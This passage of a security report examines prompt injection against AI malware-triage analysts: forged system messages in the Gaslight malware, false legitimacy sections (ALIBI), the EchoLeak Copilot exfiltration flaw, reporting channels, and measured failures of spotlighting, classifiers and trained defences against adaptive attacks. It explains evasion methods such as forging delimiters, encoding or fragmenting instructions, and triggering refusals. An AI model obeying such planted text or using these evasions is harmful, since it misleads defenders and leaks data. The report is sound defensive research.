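A NOVA-style rule could compare text with the description "messages claiming that an analysis session has failed and should stop". It could then use a model to check whether the text is written to look as if it came from the tool reading the file. Rewording the 38 messages or changing the brackets would not help the author much.

An attacker might avoid detection by changing the meaning of the fake messages. Messages reporting that the analysis had finished and found nothing could still mislead an AI analyst, but their meaning would be further from the description. The attacker could also scatter the messages among thousands of ordinary strings. The file as a whole would then have little similarity to the description, so the harness would have to test short passages one at a time.

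False alarms are the main difficulty, because ordinary programs contain real messages about expired tokens, full disks and lack of memory. Suppose a SOC scans 100,000 files, ten of which contain planted text, with a rule that catches 90% of those ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The SOC would find nine of the ten but get about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. The model test could reduce the number of false alarms, as long as the planted text did not also mislead the judging model.

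#### The technique label

Gaslight's forged messages fit best under context manipulation in Parker and colleagues' taxonomy. That label applies whatever wording or markers the attacker chooses. It would stop applying only if the attacker changed the method, for instance by writing a comment that falsely describes the program as a printer driver.

A person or a tool has to read the text before applying the label, so the label can't detect an attack by itself. It is useful afterwards, when a team wants to know how often attackers forge messages from the harness or whether its own AI analyst has ever been tested against such messages. A shared label doesn't show that two attacks are the work of one group. Pandey and Bhujang's forged log entries, written for an experiment, would get the same label as Gaslight.

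A single STIX record could link all four descriptions to the same sample. SentinelLABS published a conventional list with the hashes of Gaslight, a related program and two scripts, along with the program's signing identifier and the name under which it starts automatically. No entry describes the planted text, so a SOC that imported the list could recognise the same program but would have no indicator for the same 38 messages in a different one.

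## Who shares reports of these attacks, and what the reports leave out

Most public knowledge about planted text in malware comes from security companies that found a sample and wrote about it. Other channels for sharing reports exist, but they were mostly designed for information about stolen passwords, malicious domains or software bugs.

| Channel | What usually passes through it | Who can read it |
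|---|---|---|
| Security companies' research | Samples, planted text, file hashes, attribution | Anyone |
| Sector sharing centres | Warnings and indicators from members | Members |
| Automated Indicator Sharing | Machine-readable indicators, mostly from US agencies | Organisations that have signed an agreement |
| Gold Eagle | Software flaws discovered with AI | Software makers, operators and agencies |
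| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Anonymised reports about AI systems in use | Trusted contributors |
| OECD's AI incident monitor | Summaries based on news articles | Anyone |
| CVE records | Flaws in particular products | Anyone |

### Sector centres and government programmes

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) passes warnings between organisations in one sector, such as banking or health care. Members can tell each other things they would not publish, but outsiders can't count the warnings about prompt injection.

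The Multi-State ISAC serves state and local governments in the United States. These governments are taking on more of their own defence after changes in federal support for the centre, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026), and many have fewer than five security employees. The Center for Internet Security's pilot will test whether OpenAI's technology can help them find vulnerabilities and decide which to fix first. Such small teams have good reason to use an AI analyst, but little time to investigate and report a strange comment in a script.

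The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme sends indicators directly from machine to machine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a participant connects a client server to its own security equipment and receives indicators in real time. Indicators include newly identified techniques, so the programme could in principle carry a warning about planted text.

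In January 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which guides AI developers and users in voluntarily reporting incidents and vulnerabilities. A company whose AI security tool had followed instructions planted by an attacker could report the incident this way. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share intelligence about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The plan did not include an opening date.

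Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the White House launched in July 2026, is meant to stop companies and agencies from duplicating work on the software flaws that AI models can now find in great numbers. Engineers from industry and government check the flaws, rank them and work on fixes. Gold (2026) reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that the White House would not name the participating companies. Gold Eagle then discloses the flaws through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. A prompt injection flaw in a particular product might qualify, but a malware sample containing planted text is not a software flaw.

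A US task force on AI met on 12 November 2026 and discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, describes a discussion of possible approaches rather than a new rule. A rule that required reports of "AI-powered" attacks could leave out attacks on AI scanners, because attackers may not need AI to carry them out. UAC-0099, for example, did not need AI to add a comment about nuclear weapons to its script.

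### Legal protection in the United States

A company that shares details of an attack may fear lawsuits, antitrust action or public records requests. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called CISA 2015, but separate from the agency CISA) lets companies exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with each other and the government. It protects them from liability for sharing under its terms, exempts the exchange from antitrust law and keeps the shared information out of public records requests.

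In return, the sender must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. A company sharing a phishing email would normally remove the recipient's name but could keep the hidden text.

The Act's definition of an indicator appears broad enough to cover planted text. In the U.S. Code (2017), the definition includes information needed to describe "a method of defeating a security control". An AI analyst that screens alerts is arguably a security control, and text that makes it drop an alert is a way to defeat it. The definition also covers ways of tricking a legitimate user into defeating a control, which could describe a corrupted summary that leads a human analyst to close a case. But this is an interpretation, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specifically address AI.

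The Act's protection for defensive measures excludes those that give unauthorised access to someone else's system or substantially harm it. Of the traps described earlier, Mantis's reverse shell into the attacker's computer would probably not be protected, but its tarpit has a better claim.

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life and has since renewed it only for short periods:

- On 30 September 2025, the Act expired.
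- On 12 November 2025, Congress extended it to 30 January 2026, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reported.
- On 3 February 2026, after a second short lapse, President Trump signed a renewal to 30 September. It applied retroactively to the first expiry date, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026).
- In September 2026, a stopgap funding law moved the expiry date to 11 December.

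The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The Senate version does not include this renewal. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, will support a long extension only if it comes with new limits on CISA, an agency whose past work he considers a threat to free speech. On 30 November, Congress still had no agreed plan to fund the government after 11 December, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. The last stopgap law included a short extension of the Act, and another could do the same.

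It is hard to tell how much a lapse changes. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports that business groups warned Gold Eagle would be at risk without the Act, though these groups also want the liability protection for their members. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the first lapse seems to have had a limited effect on sharing. A company's lawyers might tolerate a few weeks without protection but object to losing it permanently. They might also be more cautious about a new kind of report, such as one on how the company's own AI analyst failed.

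### Reporting duties in Europe

The EU's NIS2 Directive requires some organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. Planted text would not make an incident significant by itself. If it helped an intruder shut down a hospital's systems, the hospital would have to report the shutdown and give the likely root cause in its final report. That report would include the fact that the text had misled an AI analyst only if the investigators had noticed it.

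From 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act requires companies that make software and connected devices to report a vulnerability in their product within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. The requirement could apply to the maker of an AI analyst if criminals used a flaw in it, but it would not apply if a researcher only demonstrated the flaw.

The EU's AI Act separately requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. Most AI analysts probably fall outside this requirement, because the Act's recitals say that components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. All these reports go to authorities, so other defenders learn about an attack only if an authority passes on a warning.

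### Databases of AI incidents

MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the ATLAS catalogue, launched AI Incident Sharing in 2024. According to MITRE, anyone can submit an incident through a public site, but only a group of trusted contributors receives the anonymised data. SecurityWeek reports that MITRE considers organisations for membership after they submit an incident. This rewards contributors, but a small SOC with nothing to report yet may miss the others' warnings.

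The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), the MITRE centre behind the project, wanted reports to cover the affected system and its users, the attacker, the AI components involved and how the incident was detected. Public reports on planted text tend to lack much the same details. In May 2025, Sundar (2025) announced that the centre's 2025 programme would continue to identify and share emerging incidents. Only members see the data, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes a case of a misled AI analyst.

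A newer proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), would also collect near misses. More than 120 technology organisations in an NVIDIA-led alliance published the plans on 4 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, the Linux Foundation argued that organisations often investigate AI incidents internally and do not share the lessons. The draft provides for confidential reports, prompt notice to anyone affected and governance that no single vendor can control. SAFE could also publish reusable tests and detection rules.

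Reports of near misses would be especially useful for attacks that use planted text, because an AI analyst that flags a malicious file in one run might label it benign in the next. A SOC that reported a failed attempt would warn others before the attack succeeded against them. But the SOC would first have to notice the planted text, and it has little reason to look for it when the AI's verdict is correct.

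### When a prompt injection gets a CVE number

Many large software companies assign the CVE numbers that identify flaws in their own products. A prompt injection can be given a CVE number when it lets an attacker cross a security boundary in a product that someone is responsible for fixing.

EchoLeak, or CVE-2025-32711, met these conditions. Aim Security found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's emails and documents, and reported it to Microsoft in early 2025. An attacker sent the victim an email containing instructions worded as if for a human reader, which helped them get past Microsoft's injection filter. When the victim later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions, and put private data into the address of an image. Without the victim clicking anything, the browser would load the image through a Microsoft service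 that the page was allowed to contact, delivering the data to the attacker.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and published the CVE in June 2025. It knew of no customers harmed by an attack, and it had already fixed its servers, so customers had nothing to install and the CVE served mainly to inform people.

EchoLeak combined a model's tendency to follow planted text with ordinary weaknesses in the software around it. Microsoft could close the route the data left by, even if other wording might still mislead the model. The CVE covers only that route, and a different route in the same product would need another number. Help Net Security reports that the CVE numbers Agent Threat Rules cites also belong to particular products, including Microsoft's Semantic Kernel and Claude Code.

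A model's general tendency to follow planted instructions is harder to record. A CVE record normally lists the affected versions and points to a fix, but the same model may run in hundreds of products, ignore the planted instructions in most runs and change its behaviour after an update. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that when a model uses access it should not have, "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". He is right about the model, but EchoLeak shows that the surrounding product can have a flaw that merits a CVE identifier. MITRE's separate catalogue of weakness types, CWE, covers the general problem in an entry on failing to neutralise input that goes into a prompt (CWE-1427), but customers can't use the entry to find out which products are affected.

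A wrong verdict from an AI analyst falls between these cases. Antivirus programs miss new malware every day, and their makers usually improve the detection without requesting a CVE. The maker of an AI analyst could reasonably do the same when a false comment causes a wrong verdict. The case for a CVE is stronger when a harness accepts a forged delimiter as its own, because the maker can change how the harness builds the prompt and tell customers which version is safe.

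The company that would be embarrassed by a CVE often decides whether to issue it. The flaws Guan found in three coding agents, for example, had no CVEs when Lyons reported on them.

### Gaslight's path into the public record

The history of Gaslight, the Mac malware with 38 fake system messages, shows how a report can gain and lose information as people share it. Someone uploaded the program to VirusTotal on 22 May 2026. In early June, Apple added the program's hash to XProtect under the rule name MACOS_BONZAI_COBUCH. A SOC could not learn from the name or the hash that the file contained text meant for an AI analyst.

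SentinelLABS published its report after Apple's update. The report includes a VirusTotal screenshot from 23 June, so defenders waited at least a month after the upload for a public explanation of the planted text. It does not name any AI tool or model that the messages misled.

SentinelLABS may have had no way to find out. It examined the program without running it under the settings the operator supplies later, which include the access token for the Telegram account that controls the malware. Defenders who recover such a token can read the operator's commands and chat history, which might identify victims. Gaslight's author kept the token out of the file and made the program replace it with a placeholder in its error messages.

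The case then entered the AI incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* contains an AI-generated explanation that classifies Gaslight as an "AI Incident", stating that misled AI tools directly contributed to security breaches and data theft. SentinelLABS had not reported any misled tools or victims. The monitor has a separate "hazard" category for potential harm, but the explanation rules it out because the malware really exists, even though the discovery of the malware does not show that the attack succeeded.

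The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's entries as its official views. But a researcher who counted the monitor's incidents would still count Gaslight among the attacks that had caused harm. Gaslight does not clearly belong in the CVE catalogue, because nobody has identified a product that it exploits.

### What is missing from the reports

Few public reports combine a real sample with a named model, a number of attempts and a result. SentinelLABS gave only the sample. LevelBlue and Cloudflare did not name the models they tested. Tenable and Guan named the products they attacked but did not say how often the attacks worked. Academic researchers such as Thornton and Shah named their models and reported the number of attempts, but they wrote the planted text themselves.

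The number of attempts matters even when every attack fails. If a company submits a sample to its AI analyst 20 times and the runs are independent, a planted text that works 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing in every run. A report also needs results for the same file without the planted text, because the model might miss the malware even then.

Published results are probably biased towards failed attacks. Check Point and Sublime both described planted text that their own products had caught, which is good publicity. A company whose product had missed the malware would have less reason to write about it.

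#### Why companies withhold details

Reports sometimes leave out details because the reporting organization doesn't know them. A company that finds a sample on VirusTotal has the attacker's text but doesn't know which AI analyst the attacker expected to read it. It could test the sample on its own tools, but this would not reveal what happened at the target.

A company that knows of a successful attack has a security reason to be careful about what it shares. Researchers can wait for a patch before publishing an ordinary software flaw, but a model may remain vulnerable to slightly different text after any fix. Naming the model could therefore direct attackers to a system they can still exploit. Details of the harness, such as its delimiters or how it responds to a refusal, would help them further.

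Companies also withhold details to protect customers, since a sample or log may reveal who was attacked and how their network is built. A company could lose sales by admitting that its AI analyst closed an alert about a real attack, and publishing a competitor's failures could lead to a dispute over the test or the software's licence.

#### The case for disclosure

Keeping quiet about whether an attack worked protects defenders less once the planted text is public, because attackers can test the text themselves on any AI tool that is free to download. Buyers of commercial AI analysts usually can't run the same test across competing products. Secrecy helps a private triage system more, because outsiders can't test it themselves and would learn from a published success rate.

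Companies can publish much of the missing information without exposing such a system. They could run each sample on a few openly available models and report the exact versions, the number of runs with and without the planted text, and how many runs ended in a correct verdict, a wrong verdict or a refusal. For a commercial product, they could tell the maker first and publish after a fix, as Tenable did with Gemini Cloud Assist. Details that would identify a customer or expose a harness could go to a confidential exchange such as MITRE's.

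Even a report that names no product could state whether anyone tested the injected text and what the harness did after the model refused. A SOC could then check whether its own harness sends a refused file to a person or drops it.

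## Defences that try to keep the model from obeying planted text

A defender can try several ways to keep planted text from affecting the model's answer. The harness can delete the text or mark it as untrusted, a separate classifier can flag it, and the model's developer can train the model to ignore it. Many of these defences worked well against known attacks but poorly against new text written to defeat them. Models released in 2026 resist planted instructions much better, but their developers have mostly tested them on tasks unlike those in a SOC.

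### Removing suspicious text

The simplest defence is a filter in the harness. It searches the extracted text for suspicious phrases, invisible characters or tiny type, and deletes what it finds or replaces it with a placeholder. The filter uses almost no resources and needs no change to the model. In the Watchtower experiment, adding a phrase filter to structured prompts lowered the attacks' average success rate from 17.3% to 13.2%, but the experiment used GPT-4o-mini, an old model. Nobody appears to have published a similar test on a 2026 model.

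A filter that deletes instructions addressed to an AI may remove the best evidence in a file that a security tool is analysing, because an honest programmer has little reason to ask a model to skip the analysis. An office assistant loses nothing from such a deletion. In Cloudflare's tests, one frontier model detected malicious scripts better when planted comments were repeated many times, and a filter that deleted the comments would have removed this advantage.

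Analysts would also lose a way to connect attacks. Talos tracks planted text across samples, and Help Net Security reports that one such text appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use.

A malware author could use the filter to hide code. If the filter deletes every line containing a suspicious phrase, the author can put such a phrase on the same line as the malicious command, and the filter will delete the command before the text reaches the model.

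A safer filter would keep the original file and change only the copy that the model reads. The harness could replace the planted text with a note that it had removed a passage addressed to an AI, and also alert an analyst. The model would then receive notice of the passage but not its wording. This still works only for text that the filter recognises.

### Whether planted text is always detectable

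Fetterman is right that a model can't follow words it never receives in a form it can interpret, but he also claims that planted text must always be plain text and is therefore always detectable. The text has to be plain only when the model reads it, which may be long after a filter has searched the file.

Encoding can hide planted instructions until after a filter has checked them. *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026) describes research in which instructions hidden in encrypted text got past the guardrails of AI assistants. Presumably the guardrails checked the text before the assistants decrypted it. Security agents also decode text as part of their job, and in the tests on the penetration-testing framework CAI, encoded commands almost always worked. A filter that flagged all encoded text would also flag a lot of ordinary software.

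A program's author could also store the message in fragments that the program joins only when it runs in a sandbox, so the complete message first appears in the sandbox's output. No public malware sample seems to do this, although the fake advertisement page that Unit 42 found split up some copies of its message and delayed decoding another.

A harness that scans only the original file would miss such a message. If it scans everything it is about to put into the prompt, including every tool's output, it will have the whole sentence in plain text. With that wider scan, Fetterman's argument still holds for text that a tool decodes or assembles, but not for text that the model decodes in its own reasoning.

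Paraphrased text is harder to deal with because it can look ordinary even in plain view. FRUITSHELL's comment is easy to find with a search because it addresses AI models directly. If it didn't, it would just be a false description of the script, and a filter would have to analyse the code to detect that. The tailored comments in *ALIBI* also made claims that honest programmers often make.

IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* describes phishing emails padded with hidden text from a newsletter or a romance novel. A filter that searches for planted instructions would miss this text because it contains none. An email filter could instead compare the text a recipient would see with the text in the message's code and report a large difference. That wouldn't work for source code, where a planted comment is as visible as any other.

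Fetterman's claim is therefore reasonable for text that openly addresses an AI, provided the harness checks every prompt. It is too strong as a general rule, because a defender who can read all the planted text in a file may still be unable to tell it from the legitimate text around it.

### Marking text as untrusted

If text gets past the filter, the harness can mark it as data. Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with special delimiters and explains the difference to the model. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the request comes last. Both methods leave the evidence intact and add only a few tokens, so they suit security work better than deleting the text.

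An attacker may try to forge the delimiters, as Gaslight's author did. The harness can make this harder by choosing a new random delimiter for each prompt. It can also escape the evidence, which means substituting a harmless equivalent for any character that could end the marked area. Pandey and Bhujang recommend escaping raw log fields by default.

None of this helps if the model recognises the genuine delimiters but still gives the text inside them too much weight. Ye and colleagues found this problem in the models they examined. The style of a passage influenced the models more than its role tags did.

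There is little evidence on recent models. Thornton gave models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 a warning about untrusted comments, which cut induced misses from 14 to 4. Anthropic and OpenAI published prompt injection results for their 2026 models, but these do not show how much marking contributes.

### Classifiers that flag injections

A classifier is a separate model that checks the untrusted text, or the main model's answer, for signs of an injection. Many classifiers are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Unlike a list of phrases, a classifier can recognise new wording if it resembles the attacks in the training data.

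Anthropic uses classifiers of this kind, which it calls probes, to inspect the results of an agent's tool calls before the model acts on them. Some of its products also offer an "auto mode", in which another classifier blocks dangerous actions. The table gives results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), with extended reasoning on. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

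| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, model alone | Scenarios broken, model alone | Added safeguard | Successful attempts, with safeguard | Scenarios broken, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | Probes | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | Probes | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 129 |

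In coding, the probes stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The perfect result in the browser came from auto mode, and Anthropic does not say how much the probes contributed to it. A triage tool that only writes a verdict takes no dangerous actions for auto mode to block, so it would benefit only from the probes.

The benefit also varies by model and safeguard version. With Claude Mythos 5, the probes lowered the rate in coding only from 0.45% to 0.41%. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that attacks in the browser succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The attacker combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment.

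When a classifier flags something, many products withhold the suspicious text or replace the answer with a refusal. A malware author could set off the classifier on purpose so that the file goes unanalysed, just as it would after a successful refusal trigger. A SOC should therefore record the flag as a finding and continue the analysis, if necessary with tools that don't use a language model.

False alarms are also likely to be more common in a SOC than in an office. A threat report may quote several prompt injections, and a classifier that blocked the report would keep its description of the attacks from reaching the AI analyst.

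### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

Developers can also train the model itself to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's instructions rank above the user's, and text from a web page or tool ranks below both. They train it on conversations in which instructions conflict, and reward it for following the source with more authority.

StruQ divides the input into one part for instructions and another for data, and trains the model on examples with attacks in the data part, where the correct answer ignores the attack. SecAlign shows the model two answers to each attacked input, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the attacker, and trains it to prefer the first. Meta SecAlign is an openly available model trained this way. Neither method needs a second model during the analysis, but a SOC that rents a commercial model has to rely on the model's developer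 to apply them.

Newer methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from a score. *Large-Scale RL Improves Instruction Hierarchy on Frontier LLMs* (2026) introduced IH-Challenge, a public set of training tasks that ordinary code can grade. When the operator's instructions included a safety policy, this training reduced unsafe behaviour in a version of GPT-5 mini from 6.6% of tests to 0.7%. That result concerns unsafe requests from users, but the model also became more resistant to instructions planted in tool results.

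OpenAI has also trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models, using as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of this kind. GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI uses it to train its commercial models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that take several exchanges and at attacks hidden in images. An AI analyst that reads screenshots in phishing emails could encounter planted text in images.

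Models' resistance to direct injection has improved faster than their resistance to indirect injection, the kind an AI analyst faces. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates when attacks came directly from the user, but higher rates when attacks came through tools and outside content. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra then reduced the failure rate for indirect attacks from 3.77% to 0.21%, and its failure rate for direct attacks was 0.01%.

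OpenAI based these tests on GPT-Red, which also helped train Astra to resist attacks, so the result partly reflects that training. The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 attacks from its red-teaming contests. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic reports a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 on a smaller set of 1,130 Gray Swan attacks. The two sets differ in difficulty, since GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 20.0% on the smaller one, so these figures can't be used to measure how much more robust Opus 5 is than Astra.

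Gray Swan's attacks try to make an agent do something harmful, such as steal data or make a payment, so they do not measure the suppression rate. A model can learn to be suspicious of an unexpected payment, but "benign" is a normal answer in triage. Training a model to ignore planted instructions may also do little against a false comment that contains no instruction.

Refusal triggers are another gap in these defences because, as ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) points out, they exploit the model's own refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests, which might help, but it does not report testing Astra on malware that contains a refusal trigger.

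### Attacks designed for the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that a defence can do well against known attacks and still fail against others. The researchers, many of whom worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. For most of these, the attack success rate originally reported was near zero. Two of the 12 were meant to stop jailbreaks, and attacks on them succeeded in 98% and 100% of cases. The table shows the other ten, which were meant to stop prompt injection.

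| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer answers that ignore the attack | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Over 90% for each |
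| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a different task and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed texts, scored how well they worked and used the best ones to write more. In the search attack, a language model rewrote promising texts, and a second model commented on the results. In the reinforcement learning attack, the attacking model itself improved through training, with five attempts in each session and 32 sessions for each case. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

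Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign. Such attacks usually come from earlier research, so a defence's developers may have trained it on the same or similar examples. The test then measures how well the defence handles familiar attacks, whereas a real attacker can write new text after the defence is in place. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break.

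Many of the successful texts looked routine. One that defeated sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before the user's. Repeating the user's request did not help, because the model could treat the extra step as part of that request. Another text defeated Data Sentinel by redefining the model's labels. In a SOC, an attacker could similarly redefine "benign" to include approved testing, without ordering the model to give a particular verdict.

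The classifiers had trouble with such texts because they contained nothing obviously malicious. A classifier strict enough to catch them would also have flagged more harmless text. Combining several classifiers did not stop the attacks either.

These results are close to a worst case for a SOC. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing power. When the target was a classifier, the attacker also saw its confidence score after each attempt. Someone attacking a private triage system normally sees neither a score nor a verdict, but could still practise on open classifiers. The people in the contest beat all 40 challenges without a classifier's scores, although they could watch the agent's actions. Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers against unsophisticated attacks, which would include most of the planted text found in malware so far.

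### Newer models and stronger tests

Claude Opus 5 is the best evidence that training can keep improving a model's resistance to prompt injection. In February 2026, an attacker with 200 attempts at Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface had a 78.6% chance of success, or 57.1% with safeguards, VentureBeat reported. In July, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts the model's browser results with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

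Anthropic's coding tests of Opus 5 were less adaptive than they sound, because the attacker had practised on earlier models and had not learned from Opus 5's own mistakes. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding test in February, yet 7% of attempts succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 in July. Either the attacks had improved or the newer model was weaker, but either way, the February result was a poor guide to the July one.

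Anthropic argues that its tests are harsher than reality in other ways, because a real attacker doesn't know the target system and risks detection with every attempt. This is less reassuring for a SOC, because an attacker can hide hundreds of variations among the hostile requests a public server receives every day, even without seeing which ones worked.

Independent tests have been less encouraging. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacking agent revised its prompts over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a protected model. Across more than 20,000 attacks on nine setups, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each leaked all the secrets.

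The only defence that didn't fail was ordinary code that searched each answer for leaked secrets before the user received it. It let none through in 15,000 attacks. This worked because the defender knew which secrets to search for. A security operations centre can't check an AI analyst's verdict in the same way, because it doesn't know beforehand which files are malicious.

*PIArena* (2026) found that defences that worked on one set of tests often failed on others, so results from a single fixed set can mislead even when the attacker does not adapt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also measured a gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, using the small open model Qwen3-4B. It tested fixed attacks on 420 cases but adaptive attacks on only 40, chosen for their vulnerability, which could make the gap look larger than it is.

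That paper's own defence has the model reason about the user's task. This should help when an email asks an agent to send money, because the payment has nothing to do with the task. It may help an AI analyst less, because a comment about whether the code is safe is relevant to the analyst's task.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) recommends combining detectors that work on different principles, for example by checking where a text came from or whether several models disagree about it, so that an attacker would have to defeat all of them with the same text. Nasr and colleagues succeeded against combined classifiers, but those classifiers mostly worked in the same way and shared similar weaknesses, so the result does not refute this idea. However, a persuasive false comment could mislead several models at once, and knowing that an attacker wrote a malware sample doesn't show which of its comments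 are false.

Other defences leave the model as it is and restrict what an agent can do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing these defences against attackers who know the restrictions and revise their text to get around them.

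## Pipeline designs that limit what a misled model can do

No filter or training method stops all planted text, so careful designers assume that some of it will mislead the model and limit the damage in advance. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

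Limiting what a misled office assistant can do mostly means restricting its tools. A SOC also has to limit how much it relies on an AI analyst's verdict, since a false "benign" may be enough for an attack to succeed.

### Passing features instead of text

SentinelLABS advises developers of triage tools to be prepared to keep hostile content out of the model entirely. The harness could examine the file with ordinary software and pass the model only the results, such as the file's size, the system functions it uses and whether it has a valid digital signature. FRUITSHELL's comment and Gaslight's 38 messages would then never reach the model.

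Withholding a program's strings from the model would remove useful evidence, since a string may be the address of the attacker's server. Many pipelines therefore include strings, section names and version details among the features, even though the attacker writes them.

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested a pipeline of this kind in *ALIBI: Adversarial Legitimacy Injection in Binary Input against LLM Malware Analyzers*. They gave Windows malware an extra section that never runs and falsely presents the program as part of a real security product, which would have good reasons to watch other programs and start automatically. Wu and Nita-Rotaru's code-comment attack, also called ALIBI, is separate work.

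Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 35 of the 50 original samples as malicious. With the story added, it classified 30 of those 35 as benign, although a plain order to call them benign changed none of its verdicts. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 classified none of the 35 as benign, but they rated 71% and 43% of them, respectively, as less severe than "malicious". These percentages use Gemini's original verdicts as the baseline, so the other two models may have given some samples the milder rating even before the attack.

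Prompting Gemini to distrust a file's claims about itself cut benign verdicts from 29 of 35 to 15. Choi and colleagues conclude that the harness should check such claims before the model reads them. To check a claim that a program comes from a known vendor, the harness can verify the program's signature, compare the name on the certificate with the vendor's, and compare the file's size and version with the genuine product's. It then labels the claim verified, unverified or contradicted.

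They propose these checks but do not test them. The checks should work well for famous products but less well for a company's own unsigned tools, whose claims would remain unverified even when true. *LCC-LLM* (2026) gives another reason to use evidence from conventional analysis tools, because models can invent indicators even when nobody is trying to deceive them.

### A quarantined model that fills in fields

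When a model has to read the attacker's text, the designer can divide the work between two models, which Willison proposed in 2023 as the dual LLM pattern. A quarantined model with no tools reads the text. A privileged model can use tools but never receives the text or anything the quarantined model writes about it. It can only pass the quarantined model's results along by variable name.

This keeps planted instructions away from the tools, but the privileged model can't base a decision on what the text says. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the quarantined model return numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, none of which can hold an instruction. It also limits the length of lists so that an attacker can't spell out a message in numbers.

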